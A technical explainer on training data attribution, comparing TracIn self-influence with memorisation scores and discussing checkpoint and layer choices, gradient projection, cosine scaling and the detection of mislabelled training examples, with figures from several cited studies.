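The size of a memorisation score has a clear meaning, unlike that of a squared gradient length. The score's average over the training set, and over random draws of that set, equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. Networks usually fit nearly all their training labels, so, as Feldman and Zhang observe, an example's score is typically close to one minus the accuracy that models trained without the example achieve on it.

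The memorisation score can differ greatly from TracIn self-influence for examples that are too hard to fit. Their gradients stay large, so their self-influence keeps growing throughout training, but their memorisation score is near zero. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained 400 language models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. They based their memorisation scores on the models' accuracy at predicting each next token, which is a word or part of a word. The hardest documents, many of them badly formatted or in foreign languages, scored low because even the models trained on them had not learned them well.

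Feldman and Zhang, and the survey *SoK* (2023), also use "self-influence" for the memorisation score, which is the effect of removing an example from the training set on the model's prediction for that example. A high self-influence may therefore mean a large gradient in one paper and a large effect of retraining without the example in another.

There is little direct evidence on how closely the gradient scores follow memorisation. Paul and colleagues compared EL2N with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation values for 1,015 CIFAR-100 images and found no correlation. But 1,015 is also the number of strongly linked training and test pairs that Feldman and Zhang selected from CIFAR-100, whose training images all have memorisation values of at least 0.25. The comparison therefore probably left out the typical, unmemorised images, on which the two scores are most likely to agree.

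Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks*, studied a narrower kind of memorisation. They added a tiny letter A to a single training image and tested whether the trained network reacted more to that letter than to random patches. They repeated this for each of the 15 images with the highest TracInCP self-influence and the 15 with the lowest. On handwritten digits, memorisation of the letter had a correlation of 0.43 with self-influence. Choosing only the extremes tends to raise a correlation, so the correlation across all images is probably weaker. They found no strong correlation on two harder datasets, where networks often memorised the letter on images with low self-influence.

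### Two identical mislabelled copies

Suppose a dataset contains the same image twice, with the same wrong label. As with the two bird photographs, removing one copy changes little, so the memorisation score of each is near zero. Their TracInCP self-influence can still be high.

We use the one-parameter model to see how much a copy changes each quantity. We train it from w = 0 on the example (1, 2) for ten epochs with a step size of 0.1, saving a checkpoint after each epoch. We assume that nothing else in the data affects w.

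| Copies in the training set | TracInCP self-influence of each copy | Removal effect of one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.055 | Almost 0 |

When the training set contains two copies of an example, each copy's self-influence score halves, while the effect of removing one copy falls by nearly 90%. With ten copies, both are low. The self-influence formula doesn't include any other example's gradient, but the copies make the model fit the label sooner, so the gradients are smaller at every checkpoint. Self-influence is therefore better than removal at detecting a pair of mislabelled copies, but it can also miss a labelling mistake that occurs many times.

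Subsample-and-retrain gives a result between the two, because the other copy is missing from about 30% of the subsets. If a model learns the wrong label whenever its training set contains at least one copy, the estimated memorisation of each copy is 0.3. With three copies, it is 0.09, even though the model learns the label just as thoroughly.

Pruthi and colleagues prefer tracking an example's effect during training to measuring the effect of removing it because of such cases. This preference is right for someone cleaning a dataset, who needs to find both bad labels, because the memorisation score may reveal neither.

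Saying that a model memorised a particular document means that it could not have predicted the text without that document. This is false if the same text appears elsewhere in the training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose a definition that would separate rare details of individual documents from common knowledge and standard templates, which a model picks up from many sources. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles in their data with at least one near-duplicate, the memorisation score had a correlation of −0.39 with the number of near-duplicates.

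A low score under this definition does not mean that the text is safe from extraction. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, each on a random half of a set of questions and answers. The set had 1,000 unique records and 100 groups of five near-duplicates, made by changing one token of the answer. Removing a unique record raised the loss on it by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for a record with near-duplicates. But when the models were given only the question, their answers overlapped more with the original text for records with near-duplicates, with an average score of 0.36, compared with 0.07 for unique records.

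Meeus and colleagues recommend looking at the influence of all the training examples on a record. The largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest for unique records, but only 1.3 times for records with near-duplicates. Using the same test on CIFAR-10, they found an image whose influence on its own prediction was 0.6680, while a near-duplicate's influence on that prediction was 0.6681.

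The right score depends on what the user plans to delete. If someone asks to have one record removed, the removal effect correctly shows that the model will still have learned the text from the other copies. If the aim is to remove the text itself, the user needs the effect of removing the whole group of copies, which neither self-influence nor the memorisation score of one copy provides.

### A memorised example with almost no gradient left

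Suppose the mislabelled image in the softmax example has a score of 16.6 at an early checkpoint, and the model later memorises it, giving the wrong label a probability of 0.99. If ‖h‖² is still 10, the image's score at the last checkpoint is at most 0.002. The correctly labelled image has a much higher score of 0.17, so a ranking based only on the last checkpoint would put the mislabelled image near the bottom.

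This is common in networks that fit their training data. In one of Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong and the model reached a training accuracy of 99.6%. Even if all its errors were on wrongly labelled images, it had fitted 96% of the wrong labels. For this reason, Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that highly influential examples can appear uninfluential at the end of training.

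Influence functions have the same weakness because they use only the final parameters, although a large inverse-Hessian weight can partly make up for a small gradient. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* compared methods on a task with a small adversarial set of handwritten digits. Influence functions and another method that uses only the final model did worse than TracIn and TracInCP by up to a factor of ten.

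A user who asks whether the model memorised the image needs the memorisation score, which would be close to 1. When retraining would take too much compute, TracInCP self-influence is a reasonable substitute, as long as at least one checkpoint was saved before the model fitted the label.

### A rare but correct example

A correctly labelled photograph of a waterbird on land may still score highly on all of these measures, because most waterbirds in the training set are on water. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) used the attribution method TRAK to estimate self-influence in a standard dataset of bird images. Birds on unusual backgrounds had higher scores than birds on the usual ones.

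Feldman gives a theoretical reason why no score of this kind can fully separate rare examples from useless ones. Suppose the data come from many subpopulations, and the training set of n examples contains only one from a particular subpopulation. If about one in n new examples comes from that subpopulation, memorising the label will noticeably improve accuracy. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorising it is almost useless. A single example isn't enough to determine which is the case, so a learner has to memorise both kinds to get the benefit.

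For a typical long-tailed distribution with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, Feldman calculates that about 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. A learner that failed to fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum. Deleting such examples can also reduce accuracy in practice. When Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of ImageNet training images with memorisation estimates of at least 0.3, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed the same number of random images.

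A user deciding whether to keep an example therefore needs its influence on other, trusted examples. With the softmax numbers, a mislabelled image and a rare but correct one can both have p = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), the second class as their label and a self-influence of 16.6, so self-influence can't distinguish them. Each can instead be compared with a correctly labelled query that has the same p and h. For the mislabelled image, the query's label is the first class and the score is −1.6, so the image is an opponent. For the rare image, the query is another member of the same rare group and its label is the second class, so the score is 16.6 and the image is a strong proponent. The comparison works only if the trusted set contains a member of the rare group.

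### An example learned entirely from similar ones

If a training set contains a thousand similar photographs of cats, the model learns to classify each one mostly from the others. The loss on any one photograph falls a long way, even though the training steps that used it contributed little to the fall. Hartley and Tsaftaris attribute low TracIn self-influence to learning that is spread over many examples with related features. The photograph's memorisation score is also near zero, because a model trained without it would still classify it correctly.

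The memorisation score is the most direct measure of whether the model depended on having this photograph in its training set. Self-influence will usually lead to the same conclusion, but it may not be zero, because even a typical image has a long gradient early in training. A large ‖h‖² can also push a typical image's score above that of a more unusual one. Neither score shows that the whole group could be removed, because each photograph is easy to replace only while most of the others remain.

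If the user instead wants to know where the model learned to recognise the photograph, self-influence leaves out almost the entire answer. It would be more useful to look at the photograph's strongest proponents among the other training images, including enough of them to account for most of the drop in the photograph's loss.

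## Choosing checkpoints, layers and scaling

To find a photograph's strongest proponents or rank a dataset by self-influence, TracInCP users have to choose which checkpoints and layers to include, and whether large gradients should carry more weight than small ones. The formula leaves these choices open, and they can change the ranking a great deal. In Captum, a library that implements TracInCP for PyTorch models, users supply their own checkpoints. The calculation includes all layers by default, but users can restrict it to chosen ones.

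### Checkpoints

Under the assumptions behind TracInCP, the scores of all training examples at a checkpoint add up to an amount roughly proportional to the drop in the query's loss since the previous checkpoint. A checkpoint therefore contributes little to the total across checkpoints if the loss barely changed in that interval. Pruthi and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, and taking more where it falls faster.

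Late checkpoints add little to the self-influence score because the example's gradients are small by then. In the ten-epoch run of the one-parameter model with a single copy of the example, the first checkpoint adds 0.32 to the total score of 1.50, and the tenth adds 0.05.

At the start of training, the loss often jumps up and down and the gradients change quickly, so the gradient at a very early checkpoint is a poor substitute for the gradients at the steps around it. Self-influence at this stage also depends mostly on the size of the vector h, as in the softmax example, and very little on the label.

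Pruthi and colleagues tested this advice on a digit classifier small enough to compute TracIn at every training step. They compared these scores with TracInCP scores for 100 test images. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full scores better than the last checkpoint did. Using more checkpoints improved the match, and checkpoints taken while the loss was falling quickly matched better than the same number taken at even intervals. Their larger experiments nevertheless used even intervals, such as epochs 30, 60 and 90 of a 90-epoch run on ImageNet.

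Checkpoints also differ in which examples they flag. On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, the researchers ranked the training images by self-influence at epochs 30, 150 and 270 and counted the mislabelled images in the top tenth of each ranking. They found more mislabelled deer and frogs at epoch 30 and more mislabelled trucks at epoch 150, probably because the network learns some classes sooner than others. A wrong label stands out most when the model already recognises the true class but has not yet memorised the wrong label, which happens at different times for different classes. A list from any one checkpoint would therefore over-represent some classes.

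The step sizes in the formula made less difference. This training run divided its learning rate by ten at epochs 90, 180 and 240, so the first three of the nine checkpoints had about 90% of the total weight. Weighting all nine equally gave similar results for finding wrong labels. Equal weights may therefore be good enough when the learning rates are unavailable, although this result comes from one network and one task.

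Many people use only the final checkpoint, because each additional one requires another pass over the training data. Often they have no alternative, since developers usually publish only a model's final parameters. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, measured how much using only the final checkpoint can worsen the results. They took a tenth of the MNIST digits, gave 20% of the training images random labels, and trained a network with 800,000 parameters. Then they ranked the images by self-influence, using either the final checkpoint or ten checkpoints.

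The table gives two measures of how well each ranking put mislabelled images first. AUC is the percentage chance that a random mislabelled image ranks above a random correctly labelled one, so a random order scores 50. Average precision (AP) gives more weight to the top of the list. A perfect ranking scores 100 on both.

| Training run | AUC, final checkpoint | AUC, ten checkpoints | AP, final checkpoint | AP, ten checkpoints |
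|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 98.7 | 99.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 |
| 100 epochs | 63.1 | 92.3 | 39.9 | 72.1 |
| 100 epochs with regularisation | 99.3 | 99.7 | 97.9 | 99.0 |

After 100 epochs without regularisation, the network had overfitted and memorised many of the wrong labels. Their gradients had nearly vanished, so using the final checkpoint to find them was not much better than guessing. Regularisation, here a penalty on large parameters, stopped the network from fitting the wrong labels, so their gradients stayed large. The final checkpoint is therefore adequate for a model that has not memorised wrong labels. In the ten-epoch run, scoring the data with the final checkpoint took 5 seconds, compared with 42 seconds for all ten checkpoints.

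### Computing the dot products

TracInCP needs a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint, and storing them all is impossible for a large model. One workaround uses the structure of the layers and gives exact results, while another introduces some random error.

The exact method extends the factorisation of the softmax output layer to any fully connected layer, which multiplies an input vector x by a matrix of weights. If g is the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, the gradient has the entries gᵢxⱼ. Every row is a multiple of x, which makes it a rank-one matrix. For a second example with vectors g′ and x′, the dot product of the two gradients is

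Σ gᵢxⱼ · g′ᵢx′ⱼ = (Σ gᵢg′ᵢ) · (Σ xⱼx′ⱼ) = (g · g′)(x · x′)

The last layer of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs. Its full gradient has 2,048,000 entries, but the shortcut uses only the 3,048 entries of g and x.

In a language model, the same weights process every token of a text, so the gradient is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each token. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, use the extended formula

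Σ (gₜ · g′ₛ)(xₜ · x′ₛ), summed over every token t of one text and every token s of the other

The shortcut's computation grows with the product of the two texts' lengths. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and two texts of 500 tokens each, it goes through 250,000 pairs of tokens and needs about 2 billion multiplications. If we have already built the full gradients, their dot product needs only 17 million. Building them takes a lot of computation, but we can then reuse them for every comparison. With enough comparisons to spread out that work, the shortcut needs less computation for this layer only if the texts have fewer than about 45 tokens. Liu and colleagues' software estimates the computation each method needs for each layer and uses the one that needs less. They ran single-checkpoint gradient comparisons on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four GPUs.

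They also shortened the vectors with random projection. This method multiplies each gradient by a random matrix G with only d rows, which turns a vector with millions or billions of entries into one with d entries. The entries of G are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. For two gradients u and v, the projected dot product is right on average:

1. Each row r of G contributes (r · u)(r · v), which multiplies out to a sum of terms rᵢrⱼuᵢvⱼ.
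2. If i and j differ, rᵢ and rⱼ are independent with mean 0, so the term is zero on average.
3. If i and j are the same, the average of rᵢ² is 1/d, so the term is uᵢvᵢ/d on average.
4. Each row therefore contributes (u · v)/d on average, and the d rows add up to u · v.

If the entries of G follow a normal distribution, the estimate of u · v has a standard deviation of √((‖u‖²‖v‖² + (u · v)²)/d). For self-influence, where u = v, this is √(2/d) times the true value, or 14% with 100 dimensions. For two gradients almost at right angles, it is about ‖u‖‖v‖/√d. With 100 dimensions, that is a tenth of the product of the lengths, or five times the true value if the cosine is 0.02. Finding proponents therefore takes many more dimensions than ranking by self-influence, and the errors are largest for the examples with the longest gradients.

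Schioppa and colleagues got consistent results for self-influence. In their ten-epoch run, exact scores from the final checkpoint had an average precision of 94.0. Projecting the gradients to 100 dimensions gave 93.9, and projecting to 10 gave 87.7. Picking 100 of the 800,000 gradient entries at random gave only 72.6, because that ignores the other entries, whereas a projection mixes all of them.

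In the overfitted run, the projected scores had an AUC of 76.6, well above the 63.1 of the exact scores. This is odd because the projected scores are only estimates of the exact ones. The 63.1 may partly reflect numerical problems with gradients that are almost zero.

Projection also makes searching faster. For ImageNet, Pruthi and colleagues reduced each gradient to 1,472 numbers, which they could store and reuse for every query. They suggest joining an example's projected gradients from all checkpoints into one vector. Standard nearest-neighbour software can then find the strongest proponents of a query without comparing it with every training example.

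### The dispute over layers

The dot product of two full gradients is the sum of the dot products for the separate layers, so a score that uses only some layers omits terms and no longer estimates the whole change in loss. It can still be useful for ranking examples. The usual choice has been the last layer, because it is small and the rank-one shortcut applies. Pruthi and colleagues used only the last layer for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a text classifier.

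Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argued that this is a poor choice for text. Their explanation is a "cancellation effect". Suppose one training example pushes a parameter up by 5 and another pushes it down by 5. The parameter ends up where it was, so it did nothing to change the model, but both examples have a long gradient there and can get large scores from it. To measure this effect for a set of weights W, they divide the total push by the actual movement:

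C(W) = (sum over examples and checkpoints of step size × gradient length) / (sum over checkpoints of the distance W moved before the next checkpoint)

The first test used a small network that sorts news articles into four topics. C was 16,789 for the bias parameters (constants added to each layer's output) and 2,555 for the weights. Only 102 of the network's about 21,000 parameters outside the word embeddings were biases, but leaving the biases out clearly improved the scores.

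Yeh and colleagues tested the scores by removing a query's strongest proponents, retraining the model and measuring the change in the probability of the query's correct class. Removing proponents should lower this probability. They repeated the test with the strongest opponents, whose removal should raise it. The table shows the average changes for scores from different layers.

| Layer | C | After removing proponents | After removing opponents |
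|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

The layers with less cancellation gave better scores. The researchers attribute the difference to "shared logic" in the later layers, which process all the texts in similar ways. The average cosine similarity between the gradients of two texts was 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last.

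"First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence" recommends computing TracIn scores from only the word embeddings, the table of vectors that represent the words at the input. A text's gradient is zero for every word it does not contain, so the dot product of two texts' gradients is a sum over the words they share. Each shared word's contribution also depends on its context, because its gradient passes back through the whole network. For two sentences that had the same label and both used "not" to negate a verb, the word contributed 0.34 to the score. When the second sentence used it in the phrase "not only", it contributed −0.05. Texts with no words in common can still have a nonzero score, because they share the markers that the software adds at the start and end of each text.

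With the language model BERT, removing a query's top proponents from a toxic-comment dataset lowered the probability of the query's correct class by 0.100 on average when the scores came from word embeddings, and by 0.013 when they came from the last layer. A measure of word overlap, multiplied by the similarity of the prediction errors, produced a drop of 0.067, so much of the advantage over the last layer came from matching words. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the overlap measure produced a drop of only 0.004, while a version of the embedding method that keeps the ten largest word gradients in each text produced a drop of 0.198. Yeh and colleagues limited their claim about the last layer to models trained as a whole to produce a single classification score, and it may not apply to models that generate text.

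Vitel and Chhabra (2025) replied in *First is Not Really Better Than Last* that cancellation is an unreliable guide to which layers to use. They support this with a theorem about a mislabelled training example, a clean one, and two sets of parameters, one with little cancellation and one with extreme cancellation. Under the theorem, there is always some query for which including the high-cancellation parameters widens the gap between the two examples' scores.

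For example, suppose each set is a single parameter. In the first, the mislabelled example has a gradient of 1 and the clean one 0.8. In the second, their gradients are 3 and −3, which cancel completely. For a query with a gradient of 1 in both parameters, the first parameter alone gives scores of 1 and 0.8, a gap of 0.2. Including the second gives 4 and −2.2, a gap of 6.2. The gap grows because gradients that cancel point in opposite directions, which here moves the two scores apart.

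But the theorem only guarantees that such a query exists. If the query's gradient in the second parameter were −0.03, the scores would be 0.91 and 0.89, and including that parameter would shrink the gap to 0.02. The theorem refutes a general rule against including high-cancellation weights, but it doesn't show that including them usually helps.

The experiments are stronger evidence. Vitel and Chhabra used eight language tasks from the GLUE benchmark and four models with up to 7 billion parameters. For most tasks, they flipped 20% of the training labels. They fine-tuned each model, took the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and scored every training example by its average influence on a set of validation examples. They removed the lowest-scoring 30%, retrained and measured test accuracy. They repeated everything with ten random seeds. The correlation between a layer's cancellation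 and the resulting accuracy was weak, between −0.3 and 0.3 depending on the model and layer.

The table divides the attention layers, which make up the body of these models, into four equal groups from input to output. It shows how often each group won when compared with the alternatives using TracIn scores.

| Layers | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
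| Word embeddings | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| First quarter | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Second quarter | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Third quarter | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Last quarter | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Output layer | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The paper concludes that the middle attention layers are generally the best choice. For TracIn, the best layers were usually in the first half of the model, and word embeddings were best only for RoBERTa, the smallest of the four models. On Llama, none of the methods did better than removing examples at random, so those results give little evidence about which layers to use.

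Both papers found that the last layer performed poorly, but this result depends on how the scores are combined. Vitel and Chhabra also tried a voting scheme, in which each correctly classified validation example votes against the training examples with the lowest scores for it. The votes depend only on the order of the scores, so a few huge scores can't dominate the total. On Mistral, voting moved TracIn on the output layer from 12th place to joint first among the filtering methods, so averaging had evidently hidden useful information in that layer.

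The two papers also removed examples for different purposes. Yeh and colleagues wanted to change one prediction, while Vitel and Chhabra removed 30% of the data to improve overall accuracy, and a layer could be good for one purpose and not the other. Vitel and Chhabra also froze the word embeddings during fine-tuning. Frozen parameters can't have changed the loss, so these embedding scores measure how similarly the model processes two examples rather than the effect of training.

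Other evidence also suggests that the best layers depend on how the model was trained. Schioppa and colleagues shuffled the translations of 256 out of 4,096 sentence pairs and tried to find those pairs by self-influence in a translation model. With gradients projected to ten dimensions, average precision was 31.3 using all layers and 23.5 using the last three decoder layers. For an image model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the top tenth of the parameters did slightly better than the full set (62.3 against 59.0).

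To choose layers for a new model, one could flip some labels on purpose and see which layers' scores best identify the flipped examples. In the GLUE experiments, the share of flipped labels among the removed examples correlated with final accuracy at 0.4 to 0.6 for averaged TracIn scores and 0.6 to 0.8 with voting. This check is useful but doesn't replace retraining.

### Long gradients dominate the ranking

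Written with the lengths of the two gradients and the angle θ between them, the TracIn score at a single checkpoint is

η ‖∇ℓ(w, z)‖ ‖∇ℓ(w, z′)‖ cos θ

For a given query, η and the length of the query's gradient are the same for every training example. The ranking therefore depends on the length of the training example's gradient, √(Self(z)/η), multiplied by the cosine between the two gradients.

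In the softmax example, the gradient is about ten times as long with the wrong label as with the right one, so for any query, the mislabelled image gets the same score with a cosine of 0.1 as the correctly labelled one would with a cosine of 0.99. Since most pairs of examples have small cosines, an image with a very long gradient will rank high for many unrelated queries.

The next table shows three training examples and two unrelated queries. Each query has a gradient of length 1, and the step size is 1.

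| Example | Gradient length | Cosine with query 1 | Cosine with query 2 | Score for query 1 | Score for query 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| B | 1 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| C | 10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

C is the top proponent of both queries, although A and B are each far more relevant to one of them. If the cosines between C's gradient and the queries' gradients were negative, C would be the top opponent of both. C would drop out of the lists only for queries whose gradients were almost exactly orthogonal to C's.

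One remedy is to leave out misclassified training examples, as Pruthi and colleagues did for both ImageNet and their text classifier. A more general remedy is to rank by the cosine between the two gradients alone. For one query at one checkpoint, dividing the dot product by the length of the training example's gradient gives the same ranking. When we average over several queries, dividing by the length of each query's gradient as well keeps the queries with the highest losses from dominating the average.

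Cosine scaling discards the length of the gradient, which determines how far a training step moved the parameters. The score therefore no longer estimates a change in loss, and the scores no longer add up to the total drop in loss. An example that the model has already fitted may have a gradient of length 0.001. If that gradient points the same way as the query's, the cosine is 1, even though training on the example would change almost nothing. Every example also has a cosine of 1 with itself, so scaled self-influence is the same for all examples and can't be used to find unusual ones.

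Scaling at each checkpoint also changes how much each checkpoint counts. The dot product gives little weight to late checkpoints because their gradients are short. After scaling, a nearly vanished gradient from the end of training counts as much as a long one from the middle, except for differences in step size, even though its direction may be mostly noise.

Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, compared scaled and unscaled scores with the results of retraining. They fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on each of two mixtures of four small datasets, then retrained it without each dataset in turn and measured the loss on a test task. Cosine scores from the final checkpoint ranked all four datasets correctly for both mixtures. Dot products from the final checkpoint and TracIn with several checkpoints both put the second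 most influential dataset first. But ranking four datasets is a very small test. In the GLUE experiments, cosine scores were among the best for Qwen but came behind TracIn for Mistral.

### Text length

Xia and colleagues used cosines in *LESS* because of a bias toward short answers, which is another effect of gradient length. As a simple case, suppose that each token has a gradient of length L and that these gradients point in unrelated directions. The gradients partly cancel, so their average over T tokens has a length of about L/√T. An answer of 10 tokens would then have a gradient ten times as long as that of an answer of 1,000 tokens.

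Real token gradients are related, so the effect is usually weaker. If they all pointed the same way, the number of tokens would make no difference. If the software sums the token losses instead of averaging them, the gradient's length in the idealized case of unrelated token gradients is about L√T, so long answers get higher scores.

Short texts can also have low scores because many of them are easy. Schioppa and colleagues ranked 100 million sentence pairs from the web by self-influence, using influence functions instead of TracIn. The lowest 1% consisted of clean but very short pairs, such as a German title meaning "Statistics Switzerland" with its translation. The correlation between length and position in the ranking was about 0.5 in the lowest 10% and −0.19 in the top 30%. A translation model trained only on the lowest 1% did much worse than one trained on the lowest 5%, probably because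 the shortest pairs were too simple for it to learn much from. Before using a ranking to choose data, it is worth comparing the lengths of the texts at its top and bottom with those in the whole dataset.

### Agreement with other attribution methods

Most of these choices would matter less if methods that need less compute produced the same rankings as gradients. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and five fine-tuning datasets. Four use gradients: plain dot products, gradients scaled to length 1, gradients adjusted for the Adam optimizer, and an approximate influence function. The others compare the model's internal states, the outputs of separate text-embedding models, or the words in the texts.

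The rankings from gradients had almost no correlation with those from text-embedding models. Agreement between different kinds of method was generally low, and much the same for all seven models. Methods of the same kind agreed better, though their rankings were still only moderately correlated. Even the influence function, which starts from the same gradients, produced rankings whose average correlation with those from gradient similarity was negligible.

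The researchers also took random pairs of training documents and tested whether one method's scores could predict which document another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. Among methods of different kinds, only word overlap and text embeddings predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy.

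Two gradient methods could predict each other's choices even though their rankings were barely correlated. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the methods agree on the relative importance of individual documents but not on the full ranking. Part of the explanation may simply be that they fitted a separate prediction rule for each query, and each rule could learn to reverse the order. If the two methods ranked documents in opposite orders for some queries, the rules would still predict well, but the positive and negative correlations would cancel in the average.

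Filtering the data by text similarity to save compute before computing gradients may therefore discard top proponents. Schoenegger and Roth recommend filtering with a method of the same kind as the final one that needs less compute, such as another gradient method. They did not retrain any models without the selected documents, so we can't tell from the disagreement which ranking is closer to the truth.

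## Does a high self-influence score mark a bad example?

People who clean datasets often sort the training examples by self-influence, then inspect or delete those at the top. Pruthi and colleagues justify this by arguing that wrongly labelled examples are outliers, and therefore strong proponents of themselves. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A wrong label conflicts with the labels of similar examples. If a picture of a cat has the label "dog", most pictures like it still have the label "cat".
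2. What the model learns from the similar pictures doesn't help it predict "dog" here, so it has to fit this picture individually.
3. Fitting a picture against the pull of all the others takes large gradients.
4. Self-influence adds up squared gradient lengths, so the picture gets a high score.

Pruthi and colleagues tested the conclusion on CIFAR-10. They trained an image classifier on the correct labels, then gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, choosing for each image the wrong label that the classifier rated most likely. Training on the altered data reduced test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. They then ranked the images by TracInCP self-influence. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and for representer points, a method that traces predictions to training examples through the last layer. Correcting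 the labels found with TracInCP also improved test accuracy more than correcting those found with the other two methods.

Even with this ranking, a person still has many labels to check. The first 20% is 10,000 images, and if it contains 4,000 of the 5,000 wrong labels, the other 6,000 images are labeled correctly. Deleting all 10,000 unchecked would then remove more correctly labeled images than mislabeled ones. Pruthi and colleagues assume that a person would check the list.

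### Wrong labels that support each other

The first step of the argument is true almost by construction when researchers change labels at random. *Integrated Influence* (2025) argues that randomly mislabelled examples should have high self-influence because they differ from each other as well as from the correct ones, so none of them helps the model fit another. But people make the same mistake repeatedly. If an annotator labels many wolves as huskies, the model can learn the mistake as a rule, and then no single wolf example produces a large gradient for long.

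In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared random label errors with systematic ones. They fine-tuned image models for 40 epochs and added up self-influence over five checkpoints. To make systematic errors, they changed 40% of the labels in the affected classes to one fixed, similar class, such as deer to horse. They also used CIFAR-100N, which is CIFAR-100 with labels from human annotators. The table gives the AUC, where a random order scores 50.

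| Dataset | Kind of error | Wrong labels | AUC of TracIn self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random class | 20.3% | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed similar class | 20.1% | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random class | 58.4% | 84.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Human annotators | 41.3% | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fixed similar class | 39.9% | 70.9 |

Systematic errors were harder to find than human errors on both datasets when the share of wrong labels was about the same. On CIFAR-100 the AUC was 21 points lower for systematic errors, which suggests that the annotators' mistakes were much less uniform. Random errors also became harder to find when they made up most of the labels. Correct labels then have less support from other examples, so their gradients are probably large too.

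### How long the gradient stays large

TracIn doesn't require the model to fit the wrong label, so the second step matters less than it seems. If the model never fits an example's label, the example's gradient stays large and keeps adding to its self-influence score. In Pruthi and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, the model still got about a tenth of its training labels wrong at the end of training, but TracIn found mislabelled digits faster than the other two methods.

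The third step fails once the model has fitted the label, because the gradient then shrinks. Li and colleagues measured how much this impairs the detection of wrong labels. Their image tests covered 22 combinations of model and dataset, with human, web and random label errors. Their text tests covered nine, with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. By the end of most runs, the models had fitted nearly all the wrong labels. The table gives the average AUC of three scores.

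| Score | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence, final model | 82.7 | 55.6 |
| Loss, final model | 83.8 | 56.4 |
| TracIn self-influence, several checkpoints | 93.5 | 76.0 |

On text, the final model's self-influence was only slightly better than guessing at finding mislabelled examples. For one model trained on news articles with human labels, the AUC was 47.4, so the mislabelled articles tended to have slightly lower scores than the others. TracIn reached 84.1 on the same articles because it included earlier checkpoints.

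The gradients contribute little to this advantage. Li and colleagues also ranked the images by their loss after only two epochs, before the models had fitted the wrong labels. Early loss had a higher AUC than TracIn in seven of the eight image settings they reported for this comparison, and was 0.1 points lower in the eighth. With 58.4% random errors on CIFAR-10, its AUC was 99.2, compared with 84.2 for TracIn. Someone who has an early checkpoint and only wants to find wrong labels can therefore start with the loss, which takes much less compute.

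If only the final model is available, the direction of the gradient is more useful than its length. Li and colleagues take the absolute value of each entry in an example's gradient and divide it by the sum of these values to get a pattern of where the example would change the network. They compare this pattern with the average pattern of each class, relabel the example as the most similar other class, and recompute its pattern. They flag the example if the new pattern fits the new class better than the old pattern fitted the old class. An image of a cat labelled "dog" activates parts of the network that other cat images activate, so changing the label to "cat" improves the fit.

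This test had an average AUC of 94.9 on images, about the same as TracIn, and 72.3 on text, slightly lower than TracIn. Comparing the raw sizes of the gradient entries, without the division, lowered the AUC on one set of human labels from 96.5 to 78.4. The gradient therefore still contains evidence of a wrong label after the model has fitted it, but self-influence loses most of that evidence by squaring and adding up the entries.

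### Good examples with high scores

All four steps lead from a wrong label to a high score. Someone cleaning a dataset needs to infer a wrong label from a high score, and the reliability of that inference also depends on how many correctly labelled examples score high. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong, and 90% of the wrong labels but only 10% of the correct ones score above some threshold. Then 4.5% of the dataset is above the threshold with a wrong label and 9.5% with a correct one, so only about a third of the high-scoring examples are mislabelled.

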